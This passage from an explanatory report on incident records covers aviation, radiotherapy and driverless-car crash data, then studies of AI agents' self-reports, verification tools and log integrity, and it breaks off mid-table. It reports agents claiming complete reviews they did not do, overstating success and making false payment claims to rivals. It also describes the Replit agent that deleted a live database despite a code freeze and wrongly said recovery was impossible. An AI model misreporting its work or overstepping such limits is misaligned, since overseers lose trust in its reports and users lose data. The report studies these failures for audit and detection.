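For several minutes the pilots roughly cancelled out each automatic command. The captain then handed control to the first officer. In the 48 seconds from 23:31:00 UTC, the automatic commands lasted about 23 seconds in total and the pilots' commands about 10. The stabilizer's position fell from 5.4 units to about 0.3 (lower numbers are more nose-down). A force sensor on the first officer's control column measured 93 pounds, so he was also pulling back hard. The trim commands alone would have made his resistance look weaker than it was.

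Two sensors that disagree can't show which one is wrong, but other readings can. The angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch minus the angle at which it is climbing. At 23:23:04 the nose was 3° above the horizon and the aircraft was climbing at about 1,500 feet per minute. An air traffic controller had just read its ground speed from radar as 322 knots, or about 32,600 feet per minute. This gives

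climb angle ≈ arctan(1,500 / 32,600) ≈ 2.6°

angle of attack ≈ 3° − 2.6° = 0.4°

This estimate ignores the wind and the aircraft's turn, so it could be a few degrees out. But 16 seconds earlier the left sensor had read 18° and the right one −3°, and only the right reading is near the estimate. The maintenance history also suggests that the left sensor was wrong. The two had agreed until engineers replaced the left one the day before the crash. The replacement had a bias of 21°, which the installation test missed.

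The recorder contained no fault message for the left sensor on either of the last two flights. Before the repair, some of the captain's speed and altitude data was visibly invalid, and warning flags appeared on his display. Afterwards, the data was wrong but passed as valid. A sensor that fails completely is often easier to detect than one whose readings are wrong by a steady, believable amount.

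The same recorder shows why it is useful to keep commands and positions together. On the previous flight, the aircraft had the same fault, and its crew landed safely. At first, the stabilizer moved after each automatic nose-down command. Then one command produced no movement, which indicated that the crew had cut off the electric trim. Later the stabilizer moved without any electrical command because the pilots were turning the trim wheel by hand.

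After landing, that crew reported some of the malfunctions, but not that it had cut off the trim or that the control column had shaken throughout the flight to warn of a stall. The recorder held evidence of both, but the next crew took off the following morning with the fault still there.

### Planned and delivered radiotherapy

A second sensor made the Lion Air fault visible. In radiotherapy, clinics can get a second measurement from outside the mechanism that moved.

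A linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of X-rays. It shapes the beam with dozens of thin metal leaves, each driven by its own motor, which slide in and out while the beam is on. The treatment plan sets the target position of each leaf. The machine's log records each leaf's expected and actual positions, every 20 milliseconds on one common type of machine. An imaging panel on the far side of the patient measures the radiation that reaches it, so its readings depend on where the leaves actually were.

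Comparing two maps of radiation point by point is harder than it sounds. Near the edge of a beam the dose falls so steeply that a harmless shift of 1 mm can produce a large difference at a fixed point. Physicists therefore use the gamma index, which allows for small errors in both dose and position. For a measured point m with dose D_m, it searches the planned points p, each with a dose D_p and a distance r from m:

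γ(m) = min over p of √[ (r / Δd)² + ((D_p − D_m) / ΔD)² ]

Here Δd is the distance allowance and ΔD the dose allowance. The point passes if γ is at most 1.

Take allowances of 3% and 2 mm, and suppose the highest planned dose is 200 centigray (cGy, a unit of absorbed radiation). If the 3% refers to this maximum, ΔD is 6 cGy. The panel measures 150 cGy at a point near the edge of the beam, where the planned dose falls by 5 cGy per millimetre:

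| Distance from the measured point | Planned dose | Distance term | Dose term | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 158 cGy | 0 | (8/6)² = 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 1 mm | 153 cGy | (1/2)² = 0.25 | (3/6)² = 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2 mm | 148 cGy | (2/2)² = 1 | (2/6)² = 0.11 | 1.05 |

The smallest value is 0.71, so the point passes, although it would fail a simple 3% comparison at the same spot. A finer search between the grid points would bring γ down to about 0.69. In the middle of the beam, where the plan might give 158 cGy for several millimetres in every direction, the same measurement would fail with a γ of 1.33, because no small shift could explain the missing dose.

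The usual limits come from the 2018 recommendations of Task Group 218 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The group recommends tolerances of 3% in dose and 2 mm in distance, leaving out points with less than 10% of the maximum dose. At least 95% of the remaining points should pass. A pass rate between 90% and 95% calls for an investigation, and one below 90% requires action, such as a new measurement or a different plan.

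A pass rate doesn't show where the failures are. If 9,600 of 10,000 points pass, the plan meets the 95% limit, but the other 400 could be scattered harmlessly or all lie over the spinal cord, so a physicist also has to look at the map. Clinics often do this test before treatment, with no patient on the table. In that case, it shows only that the machine could deliver the plan. To find out what happened in a particular session, they need its log or images.

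The log is less independent than its two columns suggest. A leaf's position sensor may count the turns of its motor. If the part connecting the motor to the leaf wears out, the motor can turn the right number of times while the leaf stops short:

1. The plan calls for a position of 20.0 mm.
2. The motor turns until its sensor reads 20.0 mm, and the controller stops it.
3. The log records an expected position of 20.0 mm and an actual position of 20.0 mm.
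4. The leaf is at 18.7 mm.

The controller and the log use the same sensor, so the sensor's error cancels out when they are compared. Recalculating the dose from the log would not reveal the error either, because the calculation would also use 20.0 mm and the gamma test would pass. In a real case that Neal and colleagues described in *Medical Physics* in 2016, images taken during treatment showed a leaf 1.3 mm from its planned position, while the log showed no difference.

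The imaging panel can also be wrong, because it can sag slightly as the machine rotates around the patient and it needs its own calibration. Those faults have little to do with a worn leaf drive, so the panel's images and the log are unlikely to contain the same error at the same time. The records would still match if someone had loaded another patient's plan, and only a check against the prescription would catch that.

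### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A car's software can also misinterpret what its sensors detect, even when every sensor is working. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet.

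A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car, and found no sensor or hardware failure that could have contributed. Its timeline counts from the moment the car hit the pedestrian:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
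| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car's software starts sending braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 | The traction control system registers an event |
| 5.8 | Unequal wheel rotation puts the car in a "degraded state" |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car drove on because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, and so chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The software estimated which side of the car had been hit from the last tracked position of the object. The pedestrian was lying on the road, largely hidden from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.

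The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the location as a place to stop.

The software classified the pedestrian only intermittently in the last second before the collision, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so a better label would not have changed the manoeuvre, though a more accurate estimate of her position might have.

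The final stop is just as easy to misread. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software stopped the car as it would for a malfunction. The stop was not a response to detecting the person underneath. Someone who saw only the entry for a degraded state might have looked for a faulty wheel.

Video from the wide-angle left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, while the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. But someone reviewing the video had to look at the right one of nine views, and no camera showed what was under the car. Exponent also declined to judge from the video how well a driver could have seen her, because cameras and eyes respond differently to light.

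A video can also mislead by ending too soon. Within minutes of the collision, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the dragging. Staff slowed it down to make a 21-second version for the media. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify employees until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed the rest of the Cruise car's data. By then the communications team had drafted a statement that the Cruise car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

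A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood on the road, and photographs from the scene were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. Quinn Emanuel could establish which employees had opened the database, but not who had looked at those photographs. An internal forensic review also could not determine which video Cruise had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the data was accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024), the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, criticized the heavy redactions in the technical analysis and described Exponent as known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the collision separately, but relied on the same two reports. His analysis can test their reasoning but adds no new measurements. Still, the main findings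 are unfavorable to Cruise, which makes it less likely that the company shaped them.

### Aligning the clocks

Exponent could time events to a hundredth of a second partly because one car had recorded almost everything and Exponent had a compilation in which the camera views were already aligned. Investigators often have to combine a car's data with footage from a shop's security camera or a passer-by's phone, whose clocks may differ by minutes.

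They can align two records by finding events that appear in both. Suppose a camera shows an impact at 12.40 seconds on its own clock, and the car's log has it at 10.00. A second impact is at 72.46 on the camera and 70.00 in the log. The camera is ahead by 2.40 seconds at first and 2.46 seconds a minute later, so it also runs slightly fast. Both corrections fit in one formula:

log time = 10.00 + (camera time − 12.40) × 60.00 / 60.06

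If a brake light comes on at 42.43 on the camera, the formula gives a log time of 40.00. With only one event recorded by both, an investigator could correct the starting difference between the clocks but not the drift.

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can miss the exact moment of an event by up to a thirtieth of a second, in which time a car at 18.6 mph travels about 11 inches. If a recorder's times are accurate only to the nearest second, the same car could be 27 feet further along the road. An investigator then can't tell from the times alone whether the driver braked before or after the impact.

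Alignment also helps catch mistakes in finished reports. In Exponent's summary, the Nissan's brake lights came on about 0.1 seconds after it struck the pedestrian, but the detailed analysis puts them 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan, which was about 1.8 seconds after the impact. The detailed version fits the rest of the timeline, so the summary probably measures the 0.1 seconds from the wrong event. Either way, the Nissan didn't brake before it hit her, but the difference matters for judging how quickly its driver reacted.

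### The recorder required for automated driving

Cruise's data was unusually rich because the company had its own reasons to collect it. The law requires much less. UN Regulation 157 covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, and it requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by the co-chair of the UN working group on these recorders, says that part of the DSSAD's purpose is to identify the status of the automated system and the driver. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (SAE, 2021), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, notes that without a human driver, the system could be the only witness to a collision.

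The recorder required by Regulation 157 makes an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry contains the type of event, any applicable reason, the date, the time to the second and the software version. These entries are often enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

A recorder of this type would not have been enough to explain the Cruise collision, though the regulation didn't apply to that car. It would have shown a detected collision and, within about two seconds, the start of a manoeuvre, but not that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact or that someone was under the car.

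Another device, the event data recorder, stores speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around a crash. The EU's rules for it, on EUR-Lex, leave out the vehicle's location and the date and time of the event. Regulation 157 partly makes up for this by requiring its own recorder to log when the event data recorder is triggered, so an investigator can attach a clock time to the crash measurements.

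Whether a recorder logs an event depends on how the rules define it. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle rules, one proposal would have recorders log an aborted lane change "manoeuvre" instead of an aborted lane change "procedure". In UN usage, the procedure starts when the indicator comes on, and the manoeuvre starts only when a wheel reaches the lane marking. A car that signalled but stopped the lane change before reaching the line would therefore have aborted a procedure but not a manoeuvre.

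UNECE's newer *DSSAD guidance document* goes further, recommending that recorders keep the time-stamped events and add continuous data around collisions, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. The UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed guidelines for the recorder in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). Drafters then moved the guidance into annexes of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and expected to settle two remaining items before meetings in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sweden asked whether Regulation 157 would be amended to match.

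According to TRL, a British transport research company, the UN is coming to expect these recorders to keep data for a defined period, protect it from tampering, and let authorized parties retrieve it in a standard format. Investigators in earlier cases sometimes had trouble retrieving data. The working group's co-chair confirmed in another report on GlobalAutoRegs that the recorder is meant for automated driving, not for systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot is one of those assistance systems.

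### Who can read the data: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, at highway speed. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon (Fortune, 2025). Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The driver said he had been using Autopilot and had looked away to pick up his phone.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed video, sensor data and messages from its internal network into one file and sent it to Tesla, according to the trade website Electrek (2025), which worked from the trial transcript. Koopman, who was not involved in the case, told a panel that Teslas routinely send the company some operating data after a crash, including whether Autopilot was on (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, 2025).

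The file was still missing from the lawsuit for years. According to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of The Washington Post, Tesla's server confirmed that it had received the file, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking removes a file from the computer's index but leaves its contents in storage until something overwrites them.

About two months later a police investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's central screen unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician there gave him data from the screen unit and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had been transmitting data during the visit. Starting the computer could set off automatic updates, which might overwrite the unlinked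 file.

In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the two units from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to find out what it held. A hacker working for the plaintiffs objected, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could examine a forensic copy of the computer's storage instead. He found the key data within minutes, along with the server's confirmation of receipt.

It is less clear what happened to Tesla's copy. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it, but the company later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Bolado (2025) reported in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. The judge did not find sufficient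 evidence that the failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It had also planned a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn the driver. At an assumed 60 mph, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. But that is the distance at which the software registered a person, and the data could not show whether a driver watching the road would have seen the couple, or the signs marking the end of the road, from further away.

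In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable, with $243 million in damages, and Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the outcome significantly. The hacker told them that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

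## What AI agents say they did

The Autopilot computer in the Key Largo crash stored measurements and messages, from which people had to work out what the car had done. An AI agent usually also writes an account of its own work, such as "I refunded the lamp". This self-report is often the only record a busy person reads.

An investigator can compare the self-report with three other pieces of evidence:

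| Evidence | In the refund | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "I refunded the lamp" | The model |
| Tool call | A request to refund $40 for the lamp order | The model, with the harness logging it |
| Tool result | "Refund pending" | The payment service, through the harness |
| Final state | The customer's balance | A reading of the account |

A report is false if the tool call, the tool result or the final state contradicts it. If the only refund request was for the desk, "I refunded the lamp" is false. A report is unsupported if the records neither contradict nor establish it. "The customer has the money" is unsupported if the payment service has replied only "pending", though it may still turn out to be true.

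### Why a false report may not be a lie

Lying normally requires believing that a statement is false and intending to deceive someone with it. The evidence in the table can show that a statement was false, but not whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

If the payment service replies "refund succeeded" and the refund later fails, the agent's report of success is false, but nothing the model had received contradicted it. The agent in the Incident-Arena stress test was in a similar position, because its test of the database had succeeded. If the service instead replies "refund failed" and the agent still reports success, the model had the correct information when it wrote the report. This is more serious, but the model may have overlooked the reply.

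Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. If evaluators can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, they may reward both equally. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The researchers did not test either explanation.

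### Reviews of files that agents never opened

To measure false reports, Smyth and colleagues gave coding agents five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Every model could take in all of a task's files at once, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

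A program counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tool results contained at least one line found only in that file. This is a lenient test, since an agent could read one line of a long file and get credit for all of it. Another AI model then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had missed.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
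|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| It missed files and admitted this | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It missed files and did not mention this | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| It missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The paper classes both silence about a gap and false claims as misleading. It counts 622 misleading runs, which is 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. Only the 409 explicit claims are false reports as defined above, because a report that doesn't mention a gap makes no claim about it that the records could contradict.

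The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them (720 of 1,237 chances to report one), compared with 32% (342 of 1,055) for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77% (367 of 478), but readers of their reports would have known that the review was incomplete.

In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This may be because the main agent repeats what its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues quote a document in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such claims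 without verifying them.

The 80.4% figure comes from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it doesn't describe agents' work in general. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Work reports from real projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between developers and agents on public software projects. In a random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not tell from the surviving records whether some claims were true. The developers had all chosen to log their sessions publicly,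 so the sample may not represent work inside companies.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a different collection, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories:

| Problem | Claims | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overstated its success | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result | 45 | 13.3% |
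| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It attributed evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one category. The 69.3% is a share of problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate their success in general. Users may also notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong explanation of why it failed, which would inflate the largest category.

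In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The pull request tracked a branch in a fork, the contributor's separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main project, so the pull request was not updated.

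The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under the expected branch name, but the pull request did not change. It eventually found that it had been uploading to the wrong copy of the project, sent the changes to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request now contained them. The merge, the tests and the first upload had all succeeded, so an investigator who checked only whether each tool call worked would have accepted the agent's "Done".

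In another case, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running, without the fix, and that the new build had not yet started.

The successful tests and the healthy result were real, so searching for invented evidence would not have exposed either report. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state the version it concerns, the conditions of any check, the supporting record and whatever the agent has not verified. In a third case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have said that the test succeeded but that the agent had not yet tried the plugin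 in the real program.

### False claims between trading agents

The coding agents reported to people who had given them work, but *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents wrote to their competitors. Each simulation typically had four agents running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They could email one another and transfer money or products. The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations with 13 models. An AI model picked out the factual claims, and a program checked them against the simulator's log.

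Of the false claims, 84.5% were about past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about product transfers. An agent might write that it had paid a rival when the log contained no such payment. The agents could have checked all 137 payment claims with a banking tool that listed recent transactions. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. They had no tool for checking the transfer claims, because the inventory tools showed only current stock, but they could have kept their own notes of transfers.

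Lack of access therefore can't explain the false payment claims, but the model may have misread the ledger, relied on older text, or written something false to gain an advantage over a rival. The researchers had AI judges look for intent to deceive in summaries of the agents' reasoning. Their main judge found explicit intent in none of 131 emails with false claims, and two other judges found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. But a summary can omit a plan to deceive. The main judge also found 69 emails that had seemed unobjectionable until it read the reasoning, which showed knowing misrepresentation. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor excludes intent behind the false claims.

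The study also can't show whether more checking would have helped. Claims that an agent made immediately after a relevant check were false 44% of the time, compared with 29% for other claims. Agents may check more often when the facts are complicated, so this gap doesn't mean that checking caused errors. After the researchers adjusted for the type of claim and the model, the difference could have been due to chance. Their own fact-checking was also imperfect, reaching the right verdict on 40 of 46 claims in a small audit.

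### Checking each claim against its source

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called Sauron, developed at the AI company Scale AI, that does not accept an agent's report as proof of its work. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. One requirement is that the Amazon total in the saved report match the account data. Sauron checks this in five steps:

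1. Search. A model called the investigator makes short queries of the agent's recorded actions and the final state. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
2. Cite. The investigator submits each finding as a claim, with the exact location of its source.
3. Check. A separate verifier fetches the source. Ordinary code compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, another model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
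4. Decide. The investigator proposes a verdict, and another component accepts it only if the verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the agent has not met the requirement.
5. Keep a receipt. Sauron lists the evidence behind the verdict, so a person can check it.

The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each consisting of a run with an inserted fault and a clean version of the same episode. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other systems with access to the full record of actions detected 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%. Sauron's advantage was especially large when the agent's claims or actions conflicted with the final state. When an action silently failed to change anything, the other two systems flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones.

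Even a 2% false-alarm rate matters when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs contained a fault, Sauron would detect about 49 of them and wrongly flag 19 of the other 950, so nearly three in ten of its alarms would be false.

Inserted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. On recorded runs with real errors, Sauron, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, located an average of 73% of the errors in general-assistant tasks and 43% in programming tasks. It identified both the location and the type of error for only 44% and 10%, respectively. These records did not include the final state, one of Sauron's main sources of evidence.

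The inserted-fault test used runs from only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, doing personal-assistant tasks. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by an agent could still mislead the checks that rely on a model. Sauron also has no "undecidable" verdict, so if it can't find enough evidence, it marks the requirement as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. Such a verdict does not prove that the agent failed.

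Yang and colleagues tested a different detector on real work reports with no inserted faults. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had labelled false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms matched those labels. In one disputed alarm, the agent had claimed that an installation command created a file. The researchers accepted this as a normal result of the command, since the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded. The detector rejected the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, a stricter standard of evidence that catches more false reports but also rejects more true ones.

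### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted the executive records that Huang used as an example. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also deleted data on over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted data from the live database.

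The agent also told Lemkin that a database rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to Lemkin's posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quoted what appears to be Replit's own guidance, which lists database changes among the things a rollback affects.

The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion but wrong about recovery. If Lemkin had accepted all of it, he might have abandoned data that he could still restore, but he tried a rollback and it worked. A log of the agent's past actions might not have corrected the mistake, because whether a rollback would work depended on what Replit had stored.

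Lemkin accused the agent of lying. Masad offered the more innocent explanation that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation. This could explain why it had no information about the rollback, but not why it stated that recovery was impossible instead of saying that it did not know. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That statement, like the university lab agent's explanations, is weak evidence of the cause.

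The public account comes largely from posts by Lemkin and Masad. The name of the command that deleted the data, as LatestLY reported it, came from the agent's own account. Masad promised an investigation into what had happened, according to NDTV, and announced that Replit was separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction or misreports what it did.

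### Whether newer models misreport less

A fair comparison would give older and newer models the same tasks and score their reports the same way. The studies above mostly compare models by capability rather than by age, so they can't settle whether newer models report their own work more accurately.

Smyth and colleagues compared more and less capable models within the Claude and GPT families on the same tasks. In the subagent experiment, capability had no clear effect on how often an incomplete review was misleading. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports in 56 of 100 runs, compared with 74 of 100 for the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra. Sol gave fewer because it finished more reviews. It left 59 incomplete, while Terra left 82. When reviews were incomplete, 95% of Sol's reports and 90% of Terra's were misleading, a difference small enough to be noise.

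OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. They did not run o3 on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether the problem became less common.

Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of developers' sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' misaligned behaviour. This doesn't establish that newer models misreport more, because the share could also have grown if developers gave agents harder work or if other problems became rarer.

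In the vending simulations, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (ρ = −0.07) between a model's profit when it ran a business alone and how often it sent misaligned emails. The comparison covered only 12 models, and "misaligned" emails included threats and price-fixing as well as false claims.

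## Whether a record is true and complete

Each check on an agent's report in the previous section compared the report with a log, a ledger or the final state, and assumed that this record was right. If the record is wrong, a true report can look false and a false one can pass. An investigator therefore has to ask three questions about the record itself:

| Question | Property | How a log of refunds could fail |
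|---|---|---|
| Did each recorded event happen? | Occurrence | It lists a $40 refund that the payment service never made |
| Does the record contain every event? | Completeness | The service made three refunds, and the log lists two |
| Has anyone changed the record since? | Integrity | It listed a $65 refund, and someone changed this to $40 |

Zhao points out that financial auditors already test occurrence and completeness separately. People who describe AI agents often conflate these properties. Zhao examines six common claims, including "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof", which needs different kinds of evidence for "complete" and "tamper-proof".

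A log can have integrity without being accurate, because the harness may write a false entry that nobody later changes. An employee who overwrites a wrong amount with the right one makes the log more accurate but breaks its integrity, so it is better to add a new entry that corrects the old one.

### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry after the first depends on both the entry and the previous hash. For three entries e₁, e₂ and e₃, the harness computes

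h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ∥ e₃)

where H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The hashes below are invented, and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the late orders | 3fa |
| 2 | Refunded the desk, $65 | b71 |
| 3 | Emailed the customer | 08c |

Suppose someone at the shop later changes $65 to $40. An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets e29 instead of b71 and can tell the entry was edited. The person could replace b71 with e29, but then the third hash would be wrong, because the harness computed it from b71. If they also recompute the third hash, as d54, the chain 3fa, e29, d54 is consistent, and an auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.

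To catch a rewritten chain, someone outside the shop needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash from before the edit. If an outside auditor saved 08c as the third hash on Friday and the log's third hash is d54 on Monday, the log has been changed. The checkpoint also reveals whether someone has removed the last entry, which the chain alone would not show because the first two entries would still form a valid chain. But a checkpoint protects only entries the harness logged before the hash was saved. If the shop sends out its latest hash at midnight, someone can rewrite a 3 p.m. entry at 4 p.m. without that checkpoint revealing the change.

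If the harness never logged the desk refund, neither the chain nor the checkpoint will reveal the omission. The harness hashes only the entries it has, the auditor saves the last hash, and the hashes match.

A digital signature adds evidence of who supplied the log. The signer uses a private key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. A thief who breaks into the shop's storage could recompute the chain but could not sign the result without the private key. The shop has the key, so it could still sign a log that it had rewritten or that was false from the start.

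Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale measures protection against change, so a log that omits half the refunds a system issued could still receive the highest grade.

### Hash chains over false records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain on records that were false from the start. They added the chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and modified aider to falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

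This result demonstrates something that already follows from how a hash chain works. The researchers also found records that were incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one similar to it, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5.

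The missing calls never ran, so leaving them out didn't hide any effects. But the record looked orderly, and an auditor who used it to find out what the agent had tried to do would be misled. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself. One of these logs had a checksum, a value for detecting changes, which the framework also computed. The other thirteen frameworks kept no such log.

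An AI model audited each framework by reading its source code, and it had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework that qualified, and agreed with the first model on 15 of the 16 verdicts. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not the finding that no framework qualified. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so it doesn't rule out that other agent software keeps such a record.

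### How often readers notice a false record

To test whether a careful reader could spot a false record without any special protection, the researchers had five harnesses attempt 14 coding tasks and gave the records to AI models from three companies. The records were useful. In the main set of runs, the models correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

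The researchers then altered 115 of these records in one place each, by removing, rewriting or adding an item. Readers saw one record at a time and had to decide whether anyone had altered it:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
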